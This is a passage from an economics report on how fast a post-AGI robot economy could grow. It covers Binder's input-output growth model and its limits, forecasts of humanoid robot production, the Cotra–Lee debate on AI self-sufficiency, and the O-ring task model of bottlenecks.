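The result depends on how many hours factories run, and most now stand idle for part of the week. The Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could produce in a national emergency, with round-the-clock shifts but realistic stops for maintenance. Binder gets a growth rate of 0.788 a year at that level of use, including the cost of robots and computers. The rate compounds continuously, so output grows by a factor of e^0.788, or 2.2, in a year and doubles in 10.6 months. The threshold for explosive growth, 30 percent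 a year, corresponds to a continuous rate of only 0.26.

| Use of factories | Growth rate with free labour | With robots and computers at expected cost | With robots and computers at ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Full production on existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

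Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two rows, because robots could do maintenance faster than people but equipment would still need to cool and tools would still wear out. He also ran a coarser version of the model for 18 rich countries. With free labour and factories working as they do today, most of the rates were between 0.39 for Germany and 0.68 for France, so the result is not peculiar to American industry.

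The fastest-growing economy would make very different things from today's. Construction would rise from 4.7 to 19.5 percent of output and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 percent. Most consumer services, such as restaurants, would drop out of the calculation because factories, mines and power stations don't need them to multiply. For the same reason, the estimate doesn't require machines that can replace doctors or babysitters.

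### What robots and servers would cost

A humanoid robot is made of much the same things as a car, such as metal, motors, electronics and batteries. Binder assumes that mass production would cut the cost of a robot body to $30,000. Tesla is aiming for $20,000, and the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, though no robot at either price can do a skilled worker's job today. A capable $30,000 robot that replaced labour at $30 an hour and worked all 8,760 hours of the year would do about $260,000 worth of work and pay for itself in six weeks.

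This is close to the best case, since the robot never stops and works as fast as a person. If it cost $100,000 and worked at half the speed, it would still be an excellent investment, paying for itself in about nine months.

A robot could pay for itself in six weeks without the number of robots doubling in that time, because its price covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. The factory's owner spreads that cost over many years. To double the number of robots quickly, companies would have to build new factories, along with the mines and power stations that supply them. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, gives a similar calculation for a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year. The robot pays for itself in five months, but the doubling time rises to one or two years when new factories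 are included. The paper then lowers this estimate to about a year, because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

Robots also need computers, as does AI that does office work. Binder bases his calculation on a server with eight AI chips, which costs about $275,000, or $425,000 including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. He uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain. Because a server can run all year and a person works about 2,000 hours, one server could replace about 130 workers. Binder puts the payback time at about a week. His own figures for wages ($70,000 a year) and the full cost of the server give about 17 days, but the difference has little effect on the growth rate.

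At these prices, robot manufacturing takes up 1.4 percent of output in the fastest-growing economy, and data centres take up 0.5 percent. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would still slow growth considerably, although Binder writes in his later article that it would not change the growth rate significantly. In the table above, the rate at emergency use falls from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time rises from under 11 months to 18. Growth would remain explosive even then.

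### What would slow the growth

Miners have already used the richest ores, and the average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to about 0.5 percent. Doubling the world's capital would take roughly as much copper as people have mined in all of history, because nearly all of that copper is still in use. Binder estimates that this would lower the grade of newly mined ore to 0.37 percent and raise the capital needed to mine each tonne by about 40 percent. Yet realistic cost increases for all metals reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02, because mining metal is a small part of the economy, iron is plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. At around ten times today's capital, however, copper grades would be close to the point at which the metal no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it might take hundreds of times as much energy.

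Oil would run short much sooner. The world has used about 1.6 trillion barrels and can recover about 1.5 trillion more. Binder estimates that doubling the capital stock would take 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, and that a fivefold increase would take at least 2.5 trillion. Coal could power many more doublings, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

An economy that gave up fossil fuels would need more capital for each unit of energy. With nuclear power at the costs projected for 2030, the growth rate at emergency use falls from 0.79 to 0.50. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage, it falls to 0.45, or 0.37 at 2023 costs. Four hours of storage would not keep factories running through the night, so an economy powered entirely by solar would need more batteries and grow even more slowly.

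Construction delays matter more in a fast-growing economy, because a half-finished factory ties up resources that could have been multiplying elsewhere. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a simple model of this. If capital could grow at a rate r without delays, but takes T years to come into use, the actual rate g satisfies g = re^(−gT). With r at 0.79, a six-month delay on all new capital reduces growth to about 0.59. If better methods doubled r, growth with the same delay would be about 0.97, an increase of about two thirds.

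Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks that robots working day and night could finish in three to six months. Since builders add materials gradually, the average delay between adding materials and finishing the factory would be about half that. But Lee (2026), in *Equipment, Structures, and the Limits of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, found that in rich countries structures have become more expensive while equipment has become cheaper, and attributed about half of the rise in construction prices since 1996 to falling productivity. The input-output tables already include the fall in productivity up to 2017, but construction would be the largest sector of the robot economy, so any further decline would slow growth considerably.

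People would also want to consume some of the output. Economists often use the Ramsey model to estimate how much people would save. In this model, growth equals (r − ρ)/θ, where r is the return on investment, ρ is how much people discount the future, and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they get richer. When ρ is small, people reinvest about 1/θ of the available output. In Binder's results, which correspond to a θ of about 1.5 and a ρ of about 0.1, this consumption cuts the growth rate nearly in half.

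The next table adds these costs one at a time, with factories at emergency use.

| Costs included | Growth rate | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 134% | 10 months |
| Robots and computers | 0.79 | 120% | 11 months |
| Twice the capital for mining, oil and gas | 0.70 | 101% | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 80% | 14 months |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 38% | 26 months |

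If factories run only as intensively as they do today, the final growth rate is 0.23, or 26 percent a year, slightly below the threshold for explosive growth.

The table is too optimistic about energy. Binder uses the doubling of mining and fuel costs as a proxy for the switch to clean power, which lowers the rate only to 0.70, but his separate estimates for clean power are 0.45 to 0.50. With the same delays and savings, the economy with solar panels and batteries would grow at a rate of roughly 0.2, or about 22 percent a year, and double every three and a half years. That is far faster than any rich country grows now, but below the explosive threshold. There would therefore be a strong incentive to keep burning gas and coal in a robot economy.

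### The years of transition

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool factories. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift from today's mix to the right one, using 71 sectors and initially holding consumption at its present level.

A simplified version treats the robot economy as a new sector that starts from nothing. Investors put a fraction s of current national output into it each year, and it reinvests everything it makes, which adds growth at a rate r. If each dollar of yearly output needs k dollars of capital, the new sector matches the whole existing economy after (1/r) × ln(1 + rk/s) years. Because s is inside a logarithm, this time depends only weakly on outside investment. Binder finds that investing 13 percent of output, about what the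 United States now spends on physical capital, would double the economy in about five years, while investing 0.1 percent would double it in about twelve.

The full model tracks energy production, which is essential to everything else and slow to expand. If factories run at emergency levels, construction has no delays and nearly all output is reinvested, the first doubling of energy output takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. With an average construction delay of half a year and half of all output saved, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second 2.3. With a one-year delay and a savings rate of 30 percent, the first takes 6.7 years. Saving more than about 70 percent of output doesn't help, because the industries that make machinery can't expand any faster.

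Tearing down existing buildings for parts would save a few months at most, because people are using most of the buildings and houses contain little that a steel mill needs. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise during the boom, because investors would compete for machinery and building workers. Factories might even hire more people for a while.

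All these dates are measured from when machines can do all the necessary work and companies know how to use them. The model leaves out two effects. Early robot factories would probably take longer to build than later ones, but companies may already have shifted much of their investment towards automation by the time AGI arrives.

### Faster ways to produce

Companies chose today's production methods when labour was expensive and capital was cheap. In the third part of his series, Binder asks what would happen if they chose again with cheap robots available. Much of the existing capital, above all office buildings, exists only to accommodate people. Removing it raises the growth rate to 0.88, after allowing for delays. Companies would also want cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, because for most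 of its working life it would be a negligible part of the capital stock.

Some old methods would become useful again. Since 1947, manufacturers have raised productivity mostly by replacing workers with machines, which increases output per worker but requires more capital for each unit of output. As a result, the free-labour growth rate calculated from US tables has more than halved since then. A robot economy could copy the methods of a 1947 steel mill, which used more workers and less machinery. Combining all these changes, Binder arrives at a central estimate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months, before consumption. This estimate is less reliable than the basic one because it extrapolates from small wage differences to a collapse in the cost of labour, and because Binder did not recalculate the limits on ore and fuel for the new mix of methods.

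### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar describe an industrial explosion that speeds up as AI first directs human workers, then runs robot factories, and finally builds with very small machines.

| Stage | Speed | Technology still missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | One-time gain of about tenfold | AI that can manage physical work |
| Autonomous robot factories | Doubling in about a year at first, then faster | AI-controlled robots that can replace manual workers |
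| Nanotechnology | Doubling in days or weeks | Tiny machines that can build almost any structure |

In the first stage, workers would wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch their work and give them instructions. The estimated tenfold gain in output is roughly the product of three guesses: individual workers become twice as productive, better management makes companies three times as productive, and the number of manual workers doubles as office workers lose their jobs to AI. The LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that this could happen within a few years.

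A tenfold gain in output is probably much too high an estimate. The threefold gain from management depends on ordinary companies matching the best ones. But according to figures in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a factory at the 90th percentile of its industry produces only about 50 percent more than average from the same inputs, and better management, research, computing and education would close only about a third of the gap. Ten times the output would also require far more machines and materials than exist, however well AI directed the workers.

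The second stage is the robot economy that Binder models, and the two estimates of its starting speed roughly agree. Davidson and Hadshar found that the value US manufacturers add each year is about half the value of their physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years. They shorten this to a year or less because AI might run factories and robots more productively than people do, cutting the time by a factor of two to four. For the real world, they give a looser estimate of "a few years". This stage requires better robots and control software, but no new way of making steel, motors or buildings.

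Binder assumes that technology stays fixed, so the growth rate in his model settles at a constant. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become cheaper as companies make more of them. Judging by other industries, they think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first doubling took a year, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. If this pattern continued, there would be infinitely many doublings within six years, which would be a mathematical singularity even without AI that redesigns itself.

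The evidence on falling costs is the weak point. In most industries costs fell over decades, while researchers were making discoveries that had little to do with how much the factories produced. If production doubled every few months, there would be less time for research between doublings, although AI would supply many more researchers. Davidson and Hadshar also extend these trends until robots use 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Their most aggressive version then gives a doubling time of less than a second, a sign that the trends can't be trusted over such a range.

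The argument for the third stage is based on biology. Fruit flies have brains and can double their numbers in days under ideal conditions, while rats take about six weeks. These animals show that complex things can reproduce quickly. But nobody knows how to build machines that do the same and also make the goods people want, so this stage depends on inventions that may never arrive.

Very fast growth might be possible with less exotic technology. In the fourth part of his series, Binder designs a solar power system that uses as little material as possible, with panels made of thin plastic film that roll out across the ground and last about a year. A power system can't multiply faster than it produces the energy needed to build more of itself. Today's silicon panels take about a year to produce that energy, while Binder's design would take about ten days with storage and 1,000 kilometres of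 transmission lines. After adding the energy needed for factories and the delays in building them, he finds that energy production could double every ten days to a month.

The design assumes decades of engineering advances. It uses layered perovskite solar cells that nobody makes on a large scale yet, and batteries with a catalyst that researchers have tested for hundreds of hours rather than a year. Binder does not conclude that the whole economy could grow this fast, because robots and chips have longer supply chains and may take longer to multiply. He also doubts that nanotechnology would do much better if it had to store energy overnight and send it over long distances, since its batteries and cables would face the same physical limits.

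### Chips, human tasks and buyers

Advanced chips may be the most serious physical bottleneck. A handful of companies make them, with equipment that takes years to produce and install. Binder, replying on LessWrong as djbinder, argues that chips make up only a small part of the capital a robot economy needs, so it could expand chip production early to make up for the long lead times. He admits that he hasn't studied the problem in detail and that his model may miss the bottleneck because it groups chips into a larger sector. The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, faster than the 2.2-fold that Binder's basic growth rate requires. But part of that growth probably came from switching existing factories to AI chips, which can't continue indefinitely.

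The number of chips needed is also very uncertain. Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power of a brain spans four orders of magnitude. If the brain's computing power is 100 times the central estimate, a $425,000 server would replace only one or two workers and take almost five years to pay for itself. Growth would be much slower than in any row of Binder's tables. Binder accepts that costs 1,000 times higher than he assumes could slow growth greatly, but expects the cost of running AI to keep falling. Robots would need chips to get started, but could eventually build chip factories too. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes this feedback loop separately.

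Another objection is that machines may never do every task. Binder replies that people who lose their jobs to machines could do the tasks that remain. If people were still needed for one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. At a doubling every 26 months, that would take a little over nine years. The reply works only if displaced workers can learn the remaining tasks and are willing to do them. A shortage of one rare skill could slow growth much earlier.

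Demand might also limit growth, since nobody needs a new car every month. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. This leaves room for about three doublings, if poorer people could pay for the goods. After that, he expects rivalry between countries to sustain growth. If two countries start out equal, and one reinvests everything and grows at a rate of 0.8 per year while the other reinvests half, the first will have about twice the output of the second after two years. Much of the later output might therefore be weapons, or machines for making more weapons.

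Rivalry makes fast growth more likely but does not guarantee it, because countries could agree on limits or stop once they felt safe. Vasco Grilo made a related criticism when sharing Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder. Grilo thinks Binder's analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is.

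## How soon capable robots could exist in large numbers

Binder's dates all start from when machines can do the physical work of a whole industrial economy. Robots in late 2026 are far from able to do this. Companies are making humanoid robots in fast-growing numbers, but most are used for entertainment, data collection or research. Before a robot economy could begin, robots would have to become capable of useful work, and factories would have to make tens of millions of them.

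### Humanoid robots in late 2026

A humanoid robot has a head, two arms and usually two legs, so that it can work in places built for people. Makers shipped more than 22,000 of them in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to the research company Counterpoint Research (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reported two other counts for the same period. Smart Analytics Global, also a research company, puts the figure at 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claims more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. Counterpoint's total for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for all of 2026, about three times as many as in 2025.

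Chinese makers shipped over 97 percent of the world's humanoid robots in the first half of the year, and Chinese customers bought over 85 percent, according to Smart Analytics Global estimates reported in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Two companies, AgiBot and Unitree, made about three quarters of the total. Fortune (2026) reported that the American companies Figure AI and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025.

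Few of the robots do industrial work. In Counterpoint's breakdown, more than 60 percent went into entertainment, research and producing training data, and about 19 percent into serving and guiding customers. Manufacturing took 13 percent and warehouses 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots. TechNode (2026) reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 percent of shipments. Both breakdowns could be right if "commercial" includes robots that companies rent out for shows or put in shops. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places rather than factories.

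Robots are getting better at using their hands. According to the University of Georgia's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask*, they can now grip things delicately, and some sensors can detect contact with human skin. Much of the progress comes from vision-language-action models, which combine written instructions with live camera images to choose the robot's movements. But a general-purpose robot is still years away, and today's robots do narrow jobs. Digit, made by the American company Agility Robotics, lifts plastic boxes off warehouse shelves with mitt-like hands and carries them to a conveyor belt. On one charge, it runs for two to three hours under heavy use or up to eight hours under lighter use, according to the investment research site Sacra.

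Long tasks require far more reliability than short demonstrations do. eWeek's *Flexion Reflect v1.0 Shows Why Humanoid Robot Software Matters* reports results from the software company Flexion's own test of its system on a 16-step mission. The system finished the whole mission 38 percent of the time after training on examples, and 90 percent after further training by trial and error. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, the success rate per step rose from about 94 to 99.3 percent. Even at the higher rate, the robot would complete a hundred steps without an error only about half the time.

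The joints wear out too. Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026), a Russian summary of The Economist's reporting, lists weak components and high prices as the main obstacles for humanoids, with some models costing $20,000. One maker, Reflex Robotics, is trying to build joints that survive 20 million bends. A joint working day and night would reach that number in a little over three years if it bent once every five seconds, or in less than eight months if it bent once a second. The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (2026) suggests that humanoids may go into homes first. Durability would matter even more in Binder's robot economy, where robots would work around the clock.

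Remote control makes progress hard to judge from videos. Black (2026) warns in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* that in staged clips, a person is usually steering the robots with a remote control or engineers have programmed the movements in advance. Counterpoint sorts robots by use rather than by how independently they work, so its figures don't show how many need an operator. People also steer some robots so that developers can use the recordings as training data.

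### What Agility's figures show about cost

Agility listed its shares on Nasdaq on November 5, 2026, through a merger that brought in about $465 million before expenses (Rojas, 2026, *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*). In 2025 it had revenue of about $1.8 million and an operating loss of nearly $140 million (Radar Digital, 2026, *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq*). Its robots have worked more than 65,000 hours, about as much as 33 full-time employees work in a year, for customers that include Toyota's Canadian factories and the warehouse company GXO.

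Agility plans to deliver the first units of its next model, Digit 5, in the first half of 2027. It will rent them out for about $8,500 a month plus $25,000 for installation, or sell them for about $200,000 each, with further fees for software and maintenance. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder, describes the rental price as comparable to the cost of human labour. Over a three-year contract, renting a robot costs about $110,000 a year including installation, which is the cost of about 70 hours of human work a week at $30 an hour. At that wage, the robot is good value only if it replaces nearly two full-time workers, so it must work long shifts at close to human speed.

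Customers will pay Agility $100,000 a year per robot for three years, so the payments would cover the previous model's $125,000 materials cost in 15 months. Black, who cites both figures, calls them a mismatch, but that compares one year's payment with the full materials cost. The larger risk is that the robots don't work well enough, because the orders, worth more than $300 million for about 1,000 robots, depend on technical targets that Agility has yet to meet.

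The purchase price is nearly seven times the $30,000 that Binder assumes for mass-produced robots. Prices in China are already much lower, though mostly for smaller or less capable machines. The US Federal Communications Commission has put Chinese robots on its import ban list.

### Whether software or hardware is the obstacle

Binder argues that robots mainly lack good control, and that AGI would supply it. Doing every remote job, including mechanical engineering and animation, requires an AI to reason about space, predict how objects will move, react in real time and keep learning. An AI with those skills could also operate machinery. Steering a robot from a distance is a remote job, so if AGI means AI that can do all remote jobs, it can control robots almost by definition. That leaves open how much work a robot could do even with a perfect operator.

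Remote-controlled machines provide the best evidence. People began using mechanical arms to handle radioactive material in the late 1940s, and have since used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see, so engineers had to program every movement. Binder adds that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Robots might need even less dexterity, because engineers could attach tools directly to the robots' arms.

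These examples show that simple hardware can do skilled work, but not that it can do so quickly or cheaply. Binder acknowledges that remote control was worth the expense only where people couldn't go themselves. An amputee with a hook often has a natural hand as well, and a lifetime's experience of how objects feel.

Touch is a central issue in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in *Asterisk* magazine between Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Lee argues that dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it is hard because the robot must apply exactly the right force. Human hands do this with a great many touch sensors, and current robots have nothing as good. The interviewer, Clara Collier, cites a further objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that engineers can't train an AI on the signals that guide human hands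 because they can't yet record them.

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but nobody has a comparable archive of physical work. The journalist James Vincent told Science Friday that robot companies hope more data will improve robots as much as it improved chatbots. Many of the humanoids sold in 2026 are collecting such data, which shows how scarce it is and how much companies are spending to get it. Robots may not need a human sense of touch. Collier notes that self-driving cars make up for the limits of their cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distances with lasers. Robot hands, he suggests, could similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared.

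Tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers never write down, is another obstacle. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because the thousands of specialists who knew which settings keep a particular machine running would be gone. Cotra replies that chipmakers would profit from training AI on this knowledge while they still had the specialists, and that a more capable AI could relearn much of it by experiment.

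AgiBot's robots sort good products from faulty ones on a factory line. The first workstation took about four months to set up, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), and later copies took one to two weeks. Once a robot system has learned a job, the knowledge is easy to copy, but an economy contains a vast number of different jobs, and each new one may need its own slow start.

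Cotra leans towards Binder's view that robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies. Flexion's result fits this view, since better training alone more than doubled the success rate. But better software won't make a joint last longer, and robot bodies may be good enough for warehouse work long before they are good enough for plumbing or electrical repairs.

### How fast factories could scale up

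Even if software made robots capable workers, companies would still have to build them. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate yearly robot production at the end of 2030 in a scenario where robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, making demand almost unlimited. They assume that ordinary engineers and workers run the expansion, and mostly leave out robots that help to build robots.

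| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Possible yearly rate at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million most likely |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | No separate estimate |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | 150–600 million |
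| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. The table's range for wheeled robots is based only on historical growth rates, while the figures for humanoids, four-legged robots and drones also account for factories or components.

The historical rates come from surges in demand. During the Second World War, annual growth in US fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, and in Soviet tank production from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold. American and European production of artillery shells had been flat before Russia invaded Ukraine, then began to grow 1.7-fold a year. Denain and Rivière find that the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large in the cases they consider most comparable. This range excludes US synthetic rubber, whose growth factor rose more than fourfold, and small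 drones worldwide, whose growth factor rose by only about a fifth.

If the same thing happened to robots, production of mature types would double every 10 to 16 months. For robotic arms, that implies roughly 3 to 8 million a year by the end of 2030. The method gives 10 to 30 million for humanoids, but Denain and Rivière lower this estimate because it ignores the time needed to build factories and expand parts supply. Wartime governments could also order car factories to make tanks, whereas robot makers would have to outbid other buyers. But a machine that could replace most manual workers might attract far more investment than any of these products did.

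A new factory would take six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. American companies could save time by converting car plants, which takes 6 to 10 months. To estimate how much factory space robots need, Denain and Rivière use Agility's plant in Oregon, which makes 150 to 500 robots a year but has a target of 10,000. They assume it could reach about 60 percent of that target, which gives roughly the same output per square foot as a car factory. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. The car industry already operates on a larger scale.

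The worst shortage is likely to be of precision reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint that reduce speed and increase force. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them. A typical humanoid needs six of one type, the planetary reducer, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year. Even if robot makers bought them all, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot, which would make the limit much lower.

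Reducers don't require the extreme precision of computer chips, and Chinese companies are already expanding production. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030, and think a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold. Other parts would run short later. For example, known supplies of torque sensors would support only about 1.25 million humanoids a year, although their study probably undercounts these sensors. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful.

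These estimates roughly agree with Binder's very different model, in which the number of robots passes 20 million after about four years. If humanoid production reached 5 to 10 million a year after three years and kept growing quickly, the total would also pass 20 million after about four years.

### From 50,000 robots a year to 100 million

Without a sudden leap, the time needed to build a large robot workforce depends mainly on how fast production grows. Suppose makers produce 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and multiply their output by a constant factor g each year. After n years, counting 2026 as the first, they will have made 50,000 × (gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1) robots. If none wear out, the stock reaches 100 million as follows:

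| Growth in output per year | Output in 2030 | Year the stock reaches 100 million | Output in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 253,000 | 2043 | 49 million |
| 100% | 800,000 | 2036 | 51 million |

Output roughly tripled in 2026, so both growth rates are well below the present one. But Denain and Rivière consider the present pace unreliable because it started from very few robots and because most buyers don't use them for productive work. Sustaining even the slower rate for 17 years would be remarkable. At either rate, robot makers would eventually need about a hundred times as many reducers as the world now produces.

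If each robot lasted only three years, the stock would reach 100 million less than a year later in both cases, because most of the robots would still be new. Once growth stopped, factories would have to make 33 million robots a year just to replace the ones that broke.

A leap in capability could bring the date forward. If output reached 5 to 10 million robots a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled annually, the total number of robots would pass 100 million in about 2034.

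### Cotra and Lee on AI that needs no people

Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI could become self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems and their robots could run the mines, factories and power stations they depend on, and keep growing, even if every person died. A robot economy would require much less, since people might still do some of the work. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance of never happening. Lee's median estimate is 50 years.

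This gap comes mainly from disagreement about when a suitable robot will exist, and little of it from manufacturing speed. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a robot with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable ones, and the lower end of his range is close to the calculation above with annual doubling. Cotra suggests that today's humanoids may already have adequate bodies, in which case the growth in production is a trend one can extrapolate. Lee believes that a suitable robot doesn't exist yet, and that nobody can predict when one will, because reliability improves unevenly. Ten years ago, he says, Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99 percent of situations correctly, but it was very hard to predict how long they would take to reach 99.99 percent.

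Lee also doubts that robots will spread quickly once they work. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches on a university campus, and expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still far from common. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects a combination of the engineering needed to make the robots reliable and easy to repair, the cost of the people who maintain them, and low profits. A robot that could do any manual job would be far more valuable than one that delivers lunches, so the comparison probably understates demand. It is more persuasive about maintenance, which gets harder as robots become more complex.

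They also disagree about how many people AI would still need for the last few tasks. Lee expects companies to pair cheap specialised robots with people who do the remaining 1 to 5 percent of each job, such as loading a machine or repairing it. Those people would have to be in many places, from a mine in Chile to the crawl spaces where technicians connect fibre-optic cables, so he thinks AI would need far more than a few thousand of them. Cotra considers a few thousand plausible, because general-purpose robots could learn many of these odd jobs at once, as language models learned to code, converse and write essays at about the same time.

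Cotra's ten-year estimate is probably too short if AI doesn't undergo runaway self-improvement, because it assumes large increases in AI's overall intelligence. She also allows for the possibility that superintelligent systems skip ordinary robots and invent tiny self-replicating machines, partly based on biology. Lee thinks such inventions might take decades. A world with AGI but no singularity would depend mostly on ordinary robots, although AI as capable as a skilled engineer could still help improve them.

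Collier asked what evidence over the next two or three years would change their minds. Cotra would track the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoids made each year and progress in general-purpose robot control. If control stagnated, she would expect the robot route to take longer. She also wants someone to map the whole chain of work behind AI, from mining to chips to electricity, and count how many people it still needs, which she guesses is tens of millions today. If that number barely fell, she would conclude that automation was slower than she expected.

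Lee would watch how many humanoids there are and what they can do, but above all what they cost and how easily owners can repair them. If the number of cheap, reliable humanoids rose rapidly, he would conclude that he was wrong, even if their hands were poor, because companies could redesign machines to have bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but few of the robots were humanoid, he would conclude that people probably remained essential. Cotra would also count progress by specialised robots, as long as they took over more of the chain.

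The number of humanoids is now rising fast enough to support Cotra's view. Cost and reliability are less encouraging, since Digit 5 will sell for about $200,000 and most humanoids still don't do industrial work. Agility must now publish quarterly results, which Black expects to cover demand, mechanical problems and how the robots compare with human workers. These results should provide some of the first regular public evidence on whether customers keep renting humanoids after trying them.

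## How tasks that machines cannot do hold back growth

Binder thinks tasks that still need people will limit a robot economy only after production has grown many times over. The Stanford economist Charles Jones expects such tasks to hold growth back from the start. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) grants that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era and that growth may well speed up. But he expects the large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the essential tasks whose slow progress limits total output.

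The idea goes back to the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory. The theory is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, as Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts. The shuttle would have been lost even if every other part had been perfect.

### The task model

Economists can describe production as a long list of tasks, such as ploughing, welding and bookkeeping. People or machines can do each task, and companies choose whichever is cheaper. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used this framework in 2019 to study AI as a form of automation. They concluded that bottlenecks might restrain growth, but that explosive growth was possible if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. In the task model, total output is

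Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Yᵢ is how much of task i the economy completes, αᵢ is the task's importance, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. As the amount of any one task falls towards zero, its term in the sum grows without limit and total output falls to zero, so every task is essential. If machines complete an unlimited amount of one task, its term falls to zero and it no longer limits output, but the terms for the other tasks keep total output finite. If σ is above one, an unlimited amount of any single task makes total output unlimited.

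At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes 1/Y = Σ αᵢ/Yᵢ. Suppose there are ten equally important tasks, each with an αᵢ of 0.1, and 100 workers spread evenly across them. If each worker completes one unit a day, the economy completes ten units of each task and total output is 10. Now suppose machines can do unlimited amounts of nine of the tasks for free. The terms for those tasks fall to zero, leaving 1/Y = 0.1/10, so output rises tenfold to 100 even if the 90 displaced workers do nothing. If they all move to the last task, the economy completes 100 units of it and output reaches 1,000, which is 100 times the original level.

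In general, if machines make a fraction β of equal tasks free, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−β))^(σ/(1−σ)) when workers stay in their current tasks, and by (1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ)) when all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table shows how much the gain depends on σ when β is 90 percent.

| Elasticity | Gain if workers stay put | Gain if all workers move |
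|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | None | 10-fold |
| 0.2 | 1.8-fold | 18-fold |
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.6 | 32-fold | 320-fold |

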